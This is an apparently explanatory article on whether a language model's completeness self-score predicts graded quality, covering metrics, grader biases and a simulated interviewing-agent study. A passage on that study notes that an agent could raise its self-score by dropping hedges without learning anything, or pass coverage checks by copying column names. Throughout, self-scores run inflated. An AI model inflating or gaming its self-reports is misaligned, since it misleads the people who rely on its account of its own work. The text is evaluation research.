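# Can a language model's own estimate of how complete its knowledge is predict how accurate it is?

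## What a completeness self-score claims, and why it is hard to give

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a vast body of existing text. It can answer questions and summarise documents. When developers connect it to a search engine or other tools, it can also carry out longer tasks step by step, and they usually call it an agent. If someone asks a model to describe a subject and then to rate how complete its description is, it will give a number, such as 8 out of 10. This number is a completeness self-score, the model's own estimate of how much of the information on the subject it knows or has found.

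People want a self-score because they often lack a reference, meaning a trusted source or an answer key, which they would need to grade the answer properly. A self-score is called reference-free because the model gives it without one. How far anyone should rely on it depends on whether it rises and falls with the quality that a grader with a reference would find. Quality covers several properties, and an answer can easily do well on one and poorly on another.

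### Where the question arises

Employees often know things about their company's data that nobody has written down, such as what a cryptically named column records. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) designed an agent that interviews employees about a data table. After each exchange, the agent rewrites its description of the table and scores the new version. It uses the score and the accompanying criticism to form its next question. The researchers tested it in a simulated company. In a real company that needed these interviews, nobody would already have the finished description.

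Open-ended research raises the same problem on a larger scale. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of identifying all clinical trials for mRNA vaccines that began in 2024. Finding twenty such trials does not show whether there are more. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent may report a scientific consensus because it missed the conflicting experiments, and that the reader has no reason to suspect a gap because the studies it does cite are real and relevant.

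An agent searching the open web must also decide when to stop. It gets no signal that its search is over, so it has to distinguish "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist", as Gupta and colleagues put it. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write user documentation, treats judging when there is enough evidence as a difficult capability in its own right. The research system for businesses in *Don't Stop Early* (2026) defines what evidence would be enough for each research step before that step begins. The agent must still decide whether it has met those conditions, but it can no longer adjust them to fit what it found.

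### Completeness and accuracy in a ten-column table

Suppose a data table has ten columns. Description A explains six of them correctly and leaves out the other four. Description B explains all ten but gets four wrong.

A description's accuracy is the share of what it states that is correct. Its completeness is the share of what it should cover that it does cover. In research on search systems, these measures are called precision and recall. A is 100% accurate and 60% complete. B is 60% accurate and, if mentioning something counts as covering it, 100% complete.

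| | Columns explained | Explained correctly | Accuracy | Completeness, any mention | Completeness, correct explanations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description A | 6 | 6 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Description B | 10 | 6 | 60% | 100% | 60% |

Both ways of counting completeness are in use. Full-knowledge recall, as Zuin and colleagues define it, requires only that the final description mention every column, so B would pass despite its errors. Gupta and colleagues count only correct items. Their recall is |S ∩ G| / |G|, where S is the set of answers the agent submits and G is the set in the answer key. By that rule A and B both score 60%, and only accuracy distinguishes them. The difference matters to people who use the table, because a blank prompts them to ask a colleague and a wrong explanation doesn't.

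The terminology also varies between papers, which can confuse readers. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023), a survey of large databases of facts, uses "completeness" only for the yes-or-no question of whether everything is there, and "recall" for the fraction that is there. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls nearly the same fraction "comprehensiveness".

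Some items also deserve more weight than others. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) weight each fact by its relevance to the question and its centrality to the topic, and compute completeness as the weight of the covered facts divided by the weight of all the facts. If each of the four columns that A skips has three times the weight of each of the six it explains, A's completeness falls from 60% to 6/18, or 33%.

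A claim that a description is complete is also a claim about what it leaves out. Razniewski and colleagues explain this with two ways of reading a database. Under the closed-world assumption, anything the database does not contain is false, while under the open-world assumption it is unknown. For example, Louis de Broglie's absence from a list of Marie Curie's students shows that he was not one of them only if the list is known to be complete. A reader who takes a self-score of 10 out of 10 at face value makes the closed-world assumption, and concludes that two columns are not linked because the description mentions no link between them. An inflated self-score therefore does harm mainly by leading readers to believe that things missing from the description do not exist, like the conflicting experiments in the example from Kim and colleagues.

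### Confidence and self-critique

Confidence is the model's stated probability that a particular answer is correct. The model that wrote A might justifiably state 95% for each of its six explanations, but those figures don't reflect the four columns that A omits. For B, 60% for each of the ten explanations would be about right, even though B mentions every column.

Research on whether models know what they know has dealt mostly with confidence and with single questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked models for P(True), the probability that an answer they had just proposed was correct. They also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, before proposing one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) classes this work as "metaknowledge", along with work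 by Lin and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-3 to express its uncertainty in words, and by Cheng and colleagues, who taught assistants to decline questions they could not answer correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) took self-knowledge to mean recognising unanswerable or unknowable questions. *KnowRL* (2025) trains two small open models to judge more consistently where their knowledge ends.

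P(IK) resembles completeness because both concern what a model knows rather than whether a given answer is right, but a P(IK) question already names the item. A model asked "Do you know what column seven records?" learns from the question that there is a column seven. With a full list of N items, the average P(IK) across the list would be an estimate of completeness. For example, if a model gives 0.95 for each of the six columns it can explain and 0.10 for each of the other four, the average is 6.1/10, or 61%, close to the true 60%. If the four unfamiliar columns are missing from the list, the average rises to 95%, even though the model's estimates for the other six are unchanged.

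Self-critique is a step in which the model lists faults or gaps in its own output, with or without a score. In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) define critique as the ability to identify flaws in a model's responses, and self-critique as a model's critique of its own responses. They relay a puzzle, which is that a model able to see a flaw in its answer should not have produced that answer. I think gaps partly escape this puzzle, because a model can notice that a column in a table lacks an explanation and still have none to give, though this applies only to gaps the model can name.

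### The unseen denominator

Completeness is the number of items present divided by the number that should be present. A grader can use a reference to count how many there should be, but a model without a reference has to estimate that total, mostly from its own knowledge.

Suppose a model has k items, lacks m others that it suspects exist, and lacks u more that it doesn't suspect exist. Its true completeness is k / (k + m + u), but the best self-score it can work out is k / (k + m), because it can't include the u items in its estimate of the total. For example, a model that has six of the ten columns, suspects one more and is unaware of the other three would score itself 6/7, or about 86%, when its true completeness is 60%. Yin and colleagues make the same distinction between a model's known unknowns (m) and its unknown unknowns (u).

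A self-score can also be too low, because a model can suspect items that do not exist, such as an eleventh column. If u were always the same proportion of the true total, and the model's suspicions were otherwise sound, self-scores would be too high throughout (a failure of calibration) but would still put descriptions in the right order, which is what rank correlation measures. I see no general reason to expect that proportion to be constant, since a model plausibly suspects least on the subjects it knows least about.

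Outside graders face the same difficulty and deal with it by openly fixing a denominator, for example by choosing a number of facts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it infeasible to define the complete set of expected facts for open-domain text, so it measures recall against a chosen number K of supported facts. Dejl and colleagues give the formula as the smaller of S/K and 1, where S is the number of verified facts in the answer. An answer with six verified facts scores 100% if K is 6, 60% if K is 10 and 20% if K is 30. Jafari and colleagues object that the right number depends on the question, the level of detail requested and what the reader needs, and that nobody can reliably infer it from models' behaviour alone. Their objection is to automatic metrics, but it applies at least as strongly to a model scoring itself.

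The other way is to build a reference. Jafari and colleagues retrieve documents on the question, break them into short single facts, merge duplicates, rank the rest by importance and keep the highest-ranked as the facts an answer should include. Dejl and colleagues compare an answer with a set of background texts and assume that these contain all the key information. So even a careful grader measures completeness relative to some collection, and the grade doesn't account for anything the collection lacks. But other people can inspect the collection and argue about it, which they can't do with a self-score.

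### Totals that are visible, inferable or unknown

How much a model has to guess depends on the task, and sometimes the total is given. The agent of Zuin and colleagues starts with the table's name and its columns, which together make ten things to explain. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) studies a task in which the input supplies every claim that the output should contain, so K is the number of those claims and scoring completeness is close to counting.

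A list of column names doesn't cover everything worth knowing about the columns. In the self-critique prompt that Zuin and colleagues wrote, a 5 out of 10 requires knowing mostly everything about all the columns, including their meanings and data types, and example values can raise the score to a 6 or 7. An 8 also requires tacit knowledge, such as which variables are good to use and which ones interact in a meaningful way. For the lower scores, the model can compare what it knows with the visible list of columns, but it has no such list of tacit knowledge for the higher scores. They also instruct the model to lower the score whenever the description admits to guessing, so a score meant to measure completeness also partly reflects confidence.

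In other tasks a model can infer the total from the kind of subject. An encyclopedia article on a hurricane usually has a section on the aftermath, so a draft without one is clearly incomplete. Kim and colleagues, whose test has agents find the passages of hidden encyclopedia articles, excluded topics such as tropical cyclones and radio stations because their articles follow nearly identical layouts, and an agent could have done well by recalling the template. Razniewski and colleagues collect further clues. A biography with no birth date is incomplete because everyone has one, but a biography that mentions no spouse may be complete. A text may also state the total outright, as in "the Nobel Prize in Physics was awarded to 218 individuals". Phrasing can also be a clue, as when a sentence saying that Marie Curie brought her daughters Irène and Eve to school suggests that she had no other children,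 because a speaker would normally have hinted at them.

Inferences like these hold for a type of entity in general but can be badly wrong about a particular one. One rule of thumb in the survey is that if a database lists any items for a person under some heading, it lists them all. The survey's sample entry for Curie lists two awards, so by this rule the entry's list of awards is complete. If she received 37 awards, the figure the survey uses, the list is only 2/37 complete, or about 5.4%.

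In the remaining tasks, which include most open-ended research, the total is unknown. Statisticians estimate such totals by repeated sampling, not from anyone's impression of thoroughness. Razniewski and colleagues describe the simplest method. A biologist catches seven fish in a pond, marks them, puts them back and fishes again the next day. If 40% of the second catch is marked, the seven were probably about 40% of the population, which makes roughly 17 fish. A related method counts the items that have turned up only once, since many one-off sightings suggest that many items are still unseen. Shakespeare's known works contain 31,534 different words, 14,376 of which occur only once. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) reports that statisticians used counts like these to conclude that he probably knew at least 35,000 more.

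Both ideas carry over to language models and to web searches. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) queries a model repeatedly and estimates its unexpressed knowledge from the items that come up only once or twice. *Coverage-Aware Web Crawling for Domain-Specific Supplier Discovery via a Web–Knowledge–Web Pipeline* (2026) estimates how many suppliers exist from the number that appear in just one or two sources, and proposes stopping when the search has found, for example, more than 85% of the estimated total in two consecutive rounds. These estimates are weak where no source ever mentions an item, since it leaves no trace in the counts, but they still draw on evidence about what is missing. A model that gives a single self-score after a single pass lacks that evidence because it has no second sample to compare with the first.

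For some subjects, completeness has no true value to estimate. Albert Einstein played the violin, but it is unclear whether going for a walk or eating chocolate would also count as a hobby. Razniewski and colleagues use this example to show that a complete list of his hobbies is not well defined. They suggest narrowing the question, for instance to hobbies that people pursue in a registered association. The fraction then has a meaning, but it excludes hobbies pursued privately, such as playing the violin at home.

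## How agreement between self-scores and graded quality is measured

To test self-scores, researchers choose subjects for which they have a reference. The model describes each subject and scores its own description. A grader then scores the same description against the reference, and the researchers compare the two sets of scores. The six cases below are invented, but the pattern is plausible.

| Case | Self-score | True completeness | Rank by self-score | Rank by true completeness |
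|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 6 | 5 |

Every self-score is too high by 0.15 to 0.50, but the descriptions with higher self-scores are mostly the more complete ones. The self-scores are therefore more useful for ranking descriptions than for estimating how complete each one is.

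### Order: Spearman's rho

Spearman's rho measures how closely two scores agree on the order of the same cases. It runs from -1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). The formula is rho = 1 - 6Σd² / (n(n² - 1)), where d is the difference between a case's ranks on the two scores and n is the number of cases. For the six cases in the table, every difference is 1 or -1, so the squares add up to 6 and rho is 1 - 36/210, or about 0.83.

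This formula is correct only if no two cases share a score, but self-scores are often tied. A model that scores itself out of 10 may give 7 or 8 to nearly everything. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, note that graders built on language models typically give discrete scores and so produce more ties than older automatic metrics. Researchers usually give tied cases the average of the ranks they occupy, then compute the Pearson correlation (which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line) between the two columns of ranks.

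Suppose the model had given 0.8 to the first four cases and 0.7 to the last two. The first four would share rank 2.5 and the last two would share rank 5.5. Rho would still be about 0.83, although the self-score would no longer distinguish between descriptions that are 40% and 70% complete. If the model had given 0.8 to all six, rho would be undefined because the ranks wouldn't vary. The short formula would still return 0.5 for this useless score, so readers of a reported rho should check how the researchers handled ties and how many different values the model used.

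### Level: R-squared and calibration error

R-squared compares a set of predictions with guessing the mean every time. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the predictions' summed squared errors to those of the mean guess. Mean completeness in the six cases is 0.45, and guessing 0.45 throughout gives squared errors that add up to 0.175. Using the self-scores as predictions gives a sum of 0.675. R-squared is 1 - 0.675/0.175, or about -2.9, so the self-scores predict completeness far worse than guessing the mean does.

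R-squared can be negative when it is calculated from raw self-scores. In regression it ranges from 0 to 1 (Liu, Carlson and Kelley, 2019, *Common language effect size for correlations*), because a regression first fits a line to the data and then measures the remaining error. Fitting a line to the six cases would raise R-squared to 0.63, and just subtracting the average overestimate of 0.32 from every self-score would raise it to 0.58. A paper that reports an R-squared for self-scores should therefore state whether it used raw or fitted scores, since only the raw-score figure describes what a user without a reference would get.

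Self-scores can rank cases well even when they are too high or too low overall. Subtracting 0.32 from every score changes no rank, so rho stays at 0.83 while R-squared improves from terrible to decent. Conversely, a model that gave every case 0.45 would be right on average, but its scores would not help in choosing between descriptions. Scores that are too high or too low overall are easier to correct than scores that rank cases badly, but the correction requires graded cases from similar subjects. This applies both to subtracting a constant and to conformal prediction, which uses graded cases to set a threshold or range with a stated error rate.

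Calibration error also measures level, but it uses group averages. The researcher groups cases with similar self-scores, finds the gap between the average self-score and the average true value in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by group size. In the table, the three cases with the highest self-scores have an average self-score of 0.85 and an average true value of 0.57. For the three with the lowest, the averages are 0.68 and 0.33, so the calibration error is 0.32. Overestimates and underestimates within a group cancel out, so calibration error can be low even when single cases have large misses, whereas R-squared includes every miss. Researchers need groups to measure the calibration of confidence, because a single answer is either right or wrong. A single description can be partly complete, so for completeness they can also report the average size of the gap across individual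 cases.

### What a rho of 0.5 is worth

Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, compares descriptions in pairs. A pair is in the right order if the description with the higher self-score is also the more complete one. Tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so without ties the share in the right order is (1 + tau)/2. The six cases form 15 pairs, of which 12 (80%) are in the right order and 3 (20%) are in the wrong order, so tau is 0.6.

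Converting rho to the share of pairs ranked in the right order requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed, usually the bivariate normal model. In this model, both scores follow bell curves and rise together in a straight line, apart from random scatter. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) gives the formulas. If r is the underlying Pearson correlation, rho in large samples is (6/π) arcsin(r/2), and the expected tau is (2/π) arcsin(r). A rho of 0.5 corresponds to an r of 0.518 and a tau of 0.346, so two random cases are ranked in the right order about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

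| Spearman's rho | Random pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

These are approximations, and a model that uses only three or four values strains them, since it leaves many pairs tied.

Under the same model, the percentage is also the chance that a case with an above-average self-score has above-average completeness. Liu and colleagues give the example of fathers' and sons' heights, which correlate at 0.40. If a father is taller than average, his son has a 63% chance of being taller than average too. The chance falls quickly as the standard rises. In another of their examples, scores on a college admission test correlate at 0.767 with scores on a military aptitude test. An applicant who scores above 22 on the admission test, slightly above the national average, has an 83% chance of being in the top half on the aptitude test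 but only a 43% chance of being in the top fifth. Likewise, a self-score that is fairly reliable for identifying better-than-average descriptions may be much less reliable for identifying nearly complete ones.

### Pass or fail: AUROC

Often the decision is yes-or-no, such as whether to accept a description or search further. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Like rho, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same whether the model gives two cases 0.99 and 0.98 or 0.9 and 0.1.

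AUROC requires each description to either pass or fail, but completeness is a fraction, so someone first has to choose a pass mark. With a pass mark of 50%, cases 1, 2 and 4 in the table pass and the other three fail. That makes nine pairs of one passing and one failing case, and the passing case has the higher self-score in eight of them, for an AUROC of 0.89. With the same self-scores, AUROC is 1.0 at a pass mark of 60% and 0.80 at 70%, so an AUROC for completeness means little without its pass mark.

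Rho is awkward for yes-or-no grades because it can't reach 1, whereas AUROC can. With half the answers correct and no ties among the scores, even a score that separates right from wrong perfectly has a rho of only about 0.87. This ceiling matters in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025), which examined 35 methods of deciding when a model should look something up. The paper checked each method's score against whether one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered correctly without searching. On the hardest of the six sets of questions, the model did so 10.6% of the time, which puts the ceiling for rho at about 0.53.

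Their main finding about self-knowledge is that most of the purpose-built retrieval methods had correlations near zero, and the ceiling doesn't explain this. One of these methods, DRAGIN, was among the best at producing correct final answers. So good answers from a search agent are weak evidence that the signal it uses to decide when to search tracks its knowledge.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also report overconfidence. Of the questions where a method predicted that the model knew the answer, this is the share where it didn't. This kind of error is the most harmful for an agent with a fixed stopping rule, but AUROC doesn't reveal it because AUROC doesn't depend on the agent's threshold.

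| Measure | Value in the six cases | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.83 | Which descriptions to check or improve first |
| AUROC | 0.89 (pass mark 50%) | Whether some threshold could separate acceptable descriptions from the rest |
| R-squared | -2.9 | Whether to use the self-score as an estimate for a single case |
| Calibration error | 0.32 | Whether a fixed rule such as "stop at 0.8" means what it appears to mean |

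### The choice of cases

A correlation depends on the set of cases as well as on the score. If the user keeps only the first four descriptions in the table, rho falls from 0.83 to 0.60, although the model is no worse at judging itself. Statisticians call this restriction of range. When the cases differ little in quality, small errors are enough to change their ranking. A test on uniformly good descriptions can therefore make a self-score look worse than a test on a mixed set would.

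Including bad cases that are easy to spot also widens the range. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) built an automatic grader for answers to questions about meetings. The grader reads the transcript, so its scores aren't self-scores, but the statistics work the same way. They tested it on 90 answers in three tiers. A strong model with access to the relevant passages wrote the first tier, and a small model with a length limit wrote the second. For the third, they damaged first-tier answers, for example by deleting all but about the first 40% of the sentences, which even a simple grader could detect. The grader's completeness scores had a rho of 0.73 with the expected ratings (95% interval 0.61 to 0.81), but they acknowledge that this figure mostly reflects differences between the tiers.

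Rank correlations work poorly for such narrow tiers, so Khairy and colleagues also paired answers from different tiers and counted how often the grader scored the better-tier answer at least as high as the other. For completeness, this happened in 97.0% of pairs of first-tier and damaged answers, and in 89.6% of pairs from the first two tiers. These percentages include ties, so a grader that gave every answer a 4 would score 100%. Ties can contribute a lot, as the results for faithfulness (whether the transcript supports the claims in an answer) show. The first two tiers had the same average faithfulness score, as the design intended, but the first-tier answer still scored at least as high in 80.7% of pairs.

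Pooling easy and hard subjects can also hide poor agreement within each group. Suppose a model describes three easy subjects, with self-scores of 0.94, 0.92 and 0.90 and true completeness of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. It also describes three hard ones, with self-scores of 0.64, 0.62 and 0.60 and true completeness of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. Within each group the self-scores are in reverse order, so the rank correlation (rho) is -1. Across all six subjects rho is 0.54, because the model gives the easy subjects higher scores than the hard ones. These scores could help someone decide which subjects need an expert, but among subjects of similar difficulty, the descriptions with lower self-scores are more complete.

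Gao and colleagues describe four ways of grouping data from studies that test several models. They wrote about the agreement between automatic metrics and human grades, but the groupings apply equally to self-scores.

| Grouping | What it correlates | Question it answers for self-scores |
|---|---|---|
| Global | All outputs of all models on all inputs, in one pool | Do high scores go with high quality anywhere in the data? |
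| Item level | One model's outputs across inputs, then averaged over models | On which subjects is this model's description less complete? |
| Input level | Different models' outputs on one input, then averaged over inputs | Which of these descriptions of one subject is best? |
| System level | Each model's average score and average quality | Which model is better overall? |

Somebody who uses one model on many subjects needs the item-level correlation. A system-level correlation can be 1 even if each model's self-scores vary at random from subject to subject, as long as models with higher average self-scores also have higher average grades. It also rests on few data points, because each model contributes only one. Gao and colleagues complain that some papers describe their correlation measure unclearly, particularly how they grouped the scores.

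The choice of measure matters in practice. They applied 12 measures (the four groupings, each with Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficient) to 32 metrics on six datasets. Any two measures produced different rankings of the metrics, and the rankings differed more when the grouping changed. Global grouping with Pearson's coefficient was the best at distinguishing metrics and gave the most stable rankings when they split the data in half. This makes it a good choice for comparing metrics, but not necessarily for a user with one model, because a global figure mixes the differences this user cares about with differences between models and between subjects.

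### Errors in the grades

The grades contain errors too, and their effect depends on whether they are related to the self-score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) work out this effect for AUROC in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. If 10% of the answers marked correct are wrong, 10% of those marked wrong are correct, and these mistakes are unrelated to the self-score, their formula gives a measured AUROC of 0.74 when the true value is 0.80. Random grading errors pull every score's AUROC towards 0.5, but as long as the grader is better than chance, the better score still has the higher AUROC on average. Random errors also shrink rank correlations, so a modest rho may be partly due to a poor grader.

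Errors that the self-score and the grade share are worse, because they can raise the agreement between them. Psychologists call this common-method variance when the same judge or method produced both measures. Suppose a model gives itself higher scores for longer descriptions, and the grader also prefers longer descriptions. If the self-score and the grade each correlate at 0.6 with length and have nothing else in common, they will correlate at 0.36 with each other, even if neither contains any information about completeness. Researchers can remove the effect of length with a partial correlation if they have measured it, but they can't remove the effect of a shared preference they haven't measured.

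The risk is greatest when the same model supplies both numbers, because it can miss an item both times if it doesn't suspect the item exists. Khairy and colleagues guarded against a milder version of this problem. GPT models wrote the answers and a GPT model graded them, so they had a model from another company, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, assign the expected ratings. This reduces the problem but doesn't rule it out, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may still share habits.

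### Length bias in tests of uncertainty scores

Santilli and colleagues looked for a shared bias of this kind in published practice. They tested eight ways of estimating a model's uncertainty about an answer, on four question-answering datasets and four models with about 7 billion parameters each (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral). They changed only the function that marked the answers right or wrong, using seven that are common in the field. Four people also marked each of 450 answers from the Qwen model.

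Several uncertainty scores depend on an answer's length because of how they are calculated. One multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word). If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer scores about 0.35 and a twenty-token answer about 0.12, so the longer answer looks more uncertain whether or not it is correct.

Many of the grading functions also penalise long answers. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words shared by the answer and the reference, and its F1 version combines the fraction of the reference's words in that sequence with the fraction of the answer's words in it. If the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris", the fractions are 1 and 1/6, and the F1 score is 0.29. Several earlier studies counted an answer as correct only if it scored above 0.5, so this one would count as wrong.

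Human marking confirmed the problem with ROUGE-L F1. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance. The human markers agreed with each other at 0.83 to 0.86. ROUGE-L F1 agreed with them at 0.00 with the 0.5 threshold, and at only about 0.46 when the threshold was lowered to 0.1. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger language model that judged whether each response matched the reference answer, reached 0.80 to 0.85. AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check factual consistency, reached 0.82 to 0.87. Both agreed with the human markers about as well as the markers agreed with each other.

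Changing the grading function also changed which uncertainty score appeared best. One baseline ignores the content of the answer and treats longer answers as less certain. It performed comparably to the real methods under graders based on word overlap or general text similarity, but came last under the two language-model judges. Some of the success that earlier studies reported may therefore have arisen because the uncertainty scores and the graders were both affected by answer length.

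Santilli and colleagues recommend using language models as judges where possible, after checking them against human marks for each new task. The recall version of ROUGE-L, which ignores surplus words, is also free of length bias, but its scores agreed less closely with human marks (0.71 to 0.75), and a model can score well on it by listing several wrong answers along with the right one.

Their recommendation applies to completeness self-scores with some caution. They studied short questions with single answers, and their uncertainty scores were computed from probabilities, repeated samples or a model's internal states rather than written by the model itself. They warn that a stated uncertainty and a language-model judge might share subtler biases, such as sensitivity to vocabulary or writing style, and that using one model in both roles could inflate the result. Even if the judge has no length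 bias, both it and the model that wrote the description could favour confident, well-organised prose.

### Grading completeness against a collection of texts

Grading how much a long description leaves out is harder than marking a single answer right or wrong. Dejl and colleagues compared three ways to grade completeness against a set of background texts. Each uses a language model to list the facts that the description covers and those it misses, and the grade is the share covered.

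- **Comparing facts.** A model splits the description and the background texts into single statements, discards those that don't bear on the question, and checks which statements imply which others. A background fact counts as covered if something in the description implies it. With 20 facts in the description and 50 in the texts, this takes 4,450 comparisons.
- **Comparing answers to questions.** A model writes questions about the content of all the texts, answers each one from the description and from the background texts, and compares the answers.
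- **Asking directly.** A model reads the question, the texts and the description together and lists what is covered and what is missing.

To test the graders, the researchers needed descriptions whose gaps they already knew. They used two datasets in which background texts contradict each other, so an answer may reflect one side, both or neither. In the first, people had labelled which sides each of 1,200 answers included. For 500 cases from the second, the researchers knew which sides were included from how the dataset was built. These labels don't give an exact percentage, so the test could only check whether a grader's scores were consistent with them.

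The strongest version of the direct method did best, matching the labels 85% of the time on average with the model Llama 4. Comparing answers reached 81% with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and depended much less on the choice of model. It also did significantly better than the direct method with three of the five models on the second dataset, where the texts were longer and contained more irrelevant detail. Comparing single facts was the least reliable method, probably because a fact is easy to misread out of context.

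Dejl and colleagues then used the best version of each of the two stronger methods to grade five models' answers to 500 questions from a Reddit forum, with three web texts as background for each question. Both methods ranked gpt-oss-120b first and Qwen 2.5 72B last, but their scores differed. gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.71 when the grader compared answers and 0.83 when it asked directly, while Qwen 2.5 72B averaged 0.66 and 0.73. The researchers think comparing answers probably gives lower scores because it breaks the texts into more and finer facts, so there are more facts for a model's answer to miss.

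Two grading methods can also rank models similarly but differ in the average grades they give. If a model scored itself 0.80 on answers that averaged 0.71 under one method and 0.83 under the other, it would be overconfident by 0.09 under the first and underconfident by 0.03 under the second. Calibration error and R-squared for completeness therefore apply only to a particular grader and the level of detail in its list of facts. Rho is safer because shifting every grade by the same amount doesn't change it, but methods that agree on which models come first and last may still disagree about single answers.

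The two graders ran on gpt-oss-20b and Llama 4, which were also two of the five models being graded, so each model sometimes graded its own answers. Giving the graders the background texts reduces this problem, but those texts can contain false claims. None of the three methods accounts for how reliable a source is, so a description loses marks for leaving such a claim out.

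## A simulation in which the truth was hidden from the agent

Zuin and colleagues invented the subject of their simulation, so they knew exactly what a complete description of it contained. They mainly wanted to test their interviewing agent, but the simulation also tests the agent's self-scores. They had a language model write the true description of a data table, spread its contents among the simulated employees of an invented company, and sent the agent to reconstruct it by questioning them. The agent never saw the true description, and it scored its own version after every exchange. After each run, the researchers compared the last self-score with grades based on the true description. They ran the simulation 864 times, always with GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024.

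### The simulated companies

For each run, the researchers randomly picked one of 18 industries, such as mining, healthcare or tourism, and a language model invented a table for it with 5 or 20 columns. The true description covered the table as a whole and gave each column's data type, meaning and example values, as well as possible relations between columns.

One employee, whom the researchers call patient zero, started out knowing every column. Knowledge of each column then spread through the company like a separate infectious disease. An employee who knew about a column could tell colleagues, but the rate of sharing fell over time according to β(t) = β₀e^(-γt), where β₀ is the starting rate and γ sets how fast it falls. The spread therefore petered out, leaving certain columns known to only some employees.

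The companies had 20, 75 or 200 employees and between 2 and 20 levels of hierarchy. The researchers also varied how readily employees shared what they knew, how quickly the sharing died down and how many informal contacts employees had outside their own teams. They simulated each of the 288 combinations of these settings three times. Some combinations are odd. For example, under the researchers' formula, a company with 20 employees and 20 levels is nearly a single chain of command, in which each boss has about one subordinate.

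The agent knew the official hierarchy but not the informal contacts. It started with a random employee at the bottom of the hierarchy and generally preferred junior staff, to avoid bothering their superiors. If someone mentioned a colleague who probably knew more, the agent moved that colleague to the top of its list. Language models also played the employees, each with a job, a personality, partial knowledge of the table and a rough idea of what their contacts knew.

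### The loop and the scoring instructions

Each exchange went through the same steps:

1. The agent asks the employee a question about the table, drawing on the chat so far and on its latest score and suggestions.
2. It rewrites its description to take in the answer.
3. It scores the new description from 0 to 10, explains the score and, if it is below 8, suggests what to add or refine.
4. It decides whether to continue with this employee or switch to another.

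The scoring instructions are the same as those described earlier. A score of about 5 means knowing nearly everything about all the columns, an 8 requires tacit knowledge, and guesswork lowers the score. The instructions also tell the model to be critical and to give a low score if data types are missing.

Zuin and colleagues ask the model to assess how complete the description is, but they define the score as a rating of quality. The penalty for guesswork also applies only when the guess is worded as a guess. If the agent guesses what a column means and drops the word "probably" when it next rewrites the description, the penalty no longer applies and the score can rise, although the agent has learned nothing.

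The model also writes its score before its explanation, so the explanation can't have influenced the score. A prompt that asked for a list of gaps first might have produced a different score, but the researchers didn't test that order.

### What the agent recovered

In 820 of the 864 runs (94.9%), the final description mentioned every column of the table. In the other 44, it mentioned about 77% of the columns on average. The agent knew the column names from the start, so it could have mentioned every column by copying out its initial list, without learning anything from anybody.

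Across all the runs, the descriptions mentioned about 98.8% of the columns, which leaves very little variation for a self-score to predict. Zuin and colleagues don't report a correlation between the self-score and the share of columns mentioned. They report its correlations with four other grades, three of which don't measure completeness directly.

METEOR compares two texts by matching identical words, words with the same stem and synonyms. It then combines precision (the share of words in the agent's description that have a match) and recall (the share of words in the true description that have one). Suppose the true description of a column is "date on which the customer placed the order" and the agent writes "when a client ordered". "Client" matches "customer" and "ordered" matches "order", so precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/8. Their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower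 of the two, is 0.33. Standard versions of METEOR also give recall extra weight and deduct points for scattered matches, so they would score this correct description even lower. The average in the study was 0.17, but a low score can mean either that the agent described the columns in different words or that it described them badly.

The researchers also had a language model grade each column's description from 1 to 5 for coherence and faithfulness, using G-Eval, a method in which the model reasons through a form before giving a score. Coherence averaged 2.65 and faithfulness 4.37. The paper doesn't include the definitions given to the grader. Faithfulness usually means that the source supports everything in the text, so this grade would measure accuracy rather than completeness.

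For the remaining grade, the researchers gave the agent's own critic the true description and had it score the final description again. This informed self-score is the only one of the four grades that uses the completeness rubric and the only one based on the description as a whole. The other three are averages of scores for individual columns. The tacit knowledge that separates an 8 from a 7 is partly about how columns relate to each other, so the upper end of the scale has hardly any outside check.

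### How much the true description changed the score

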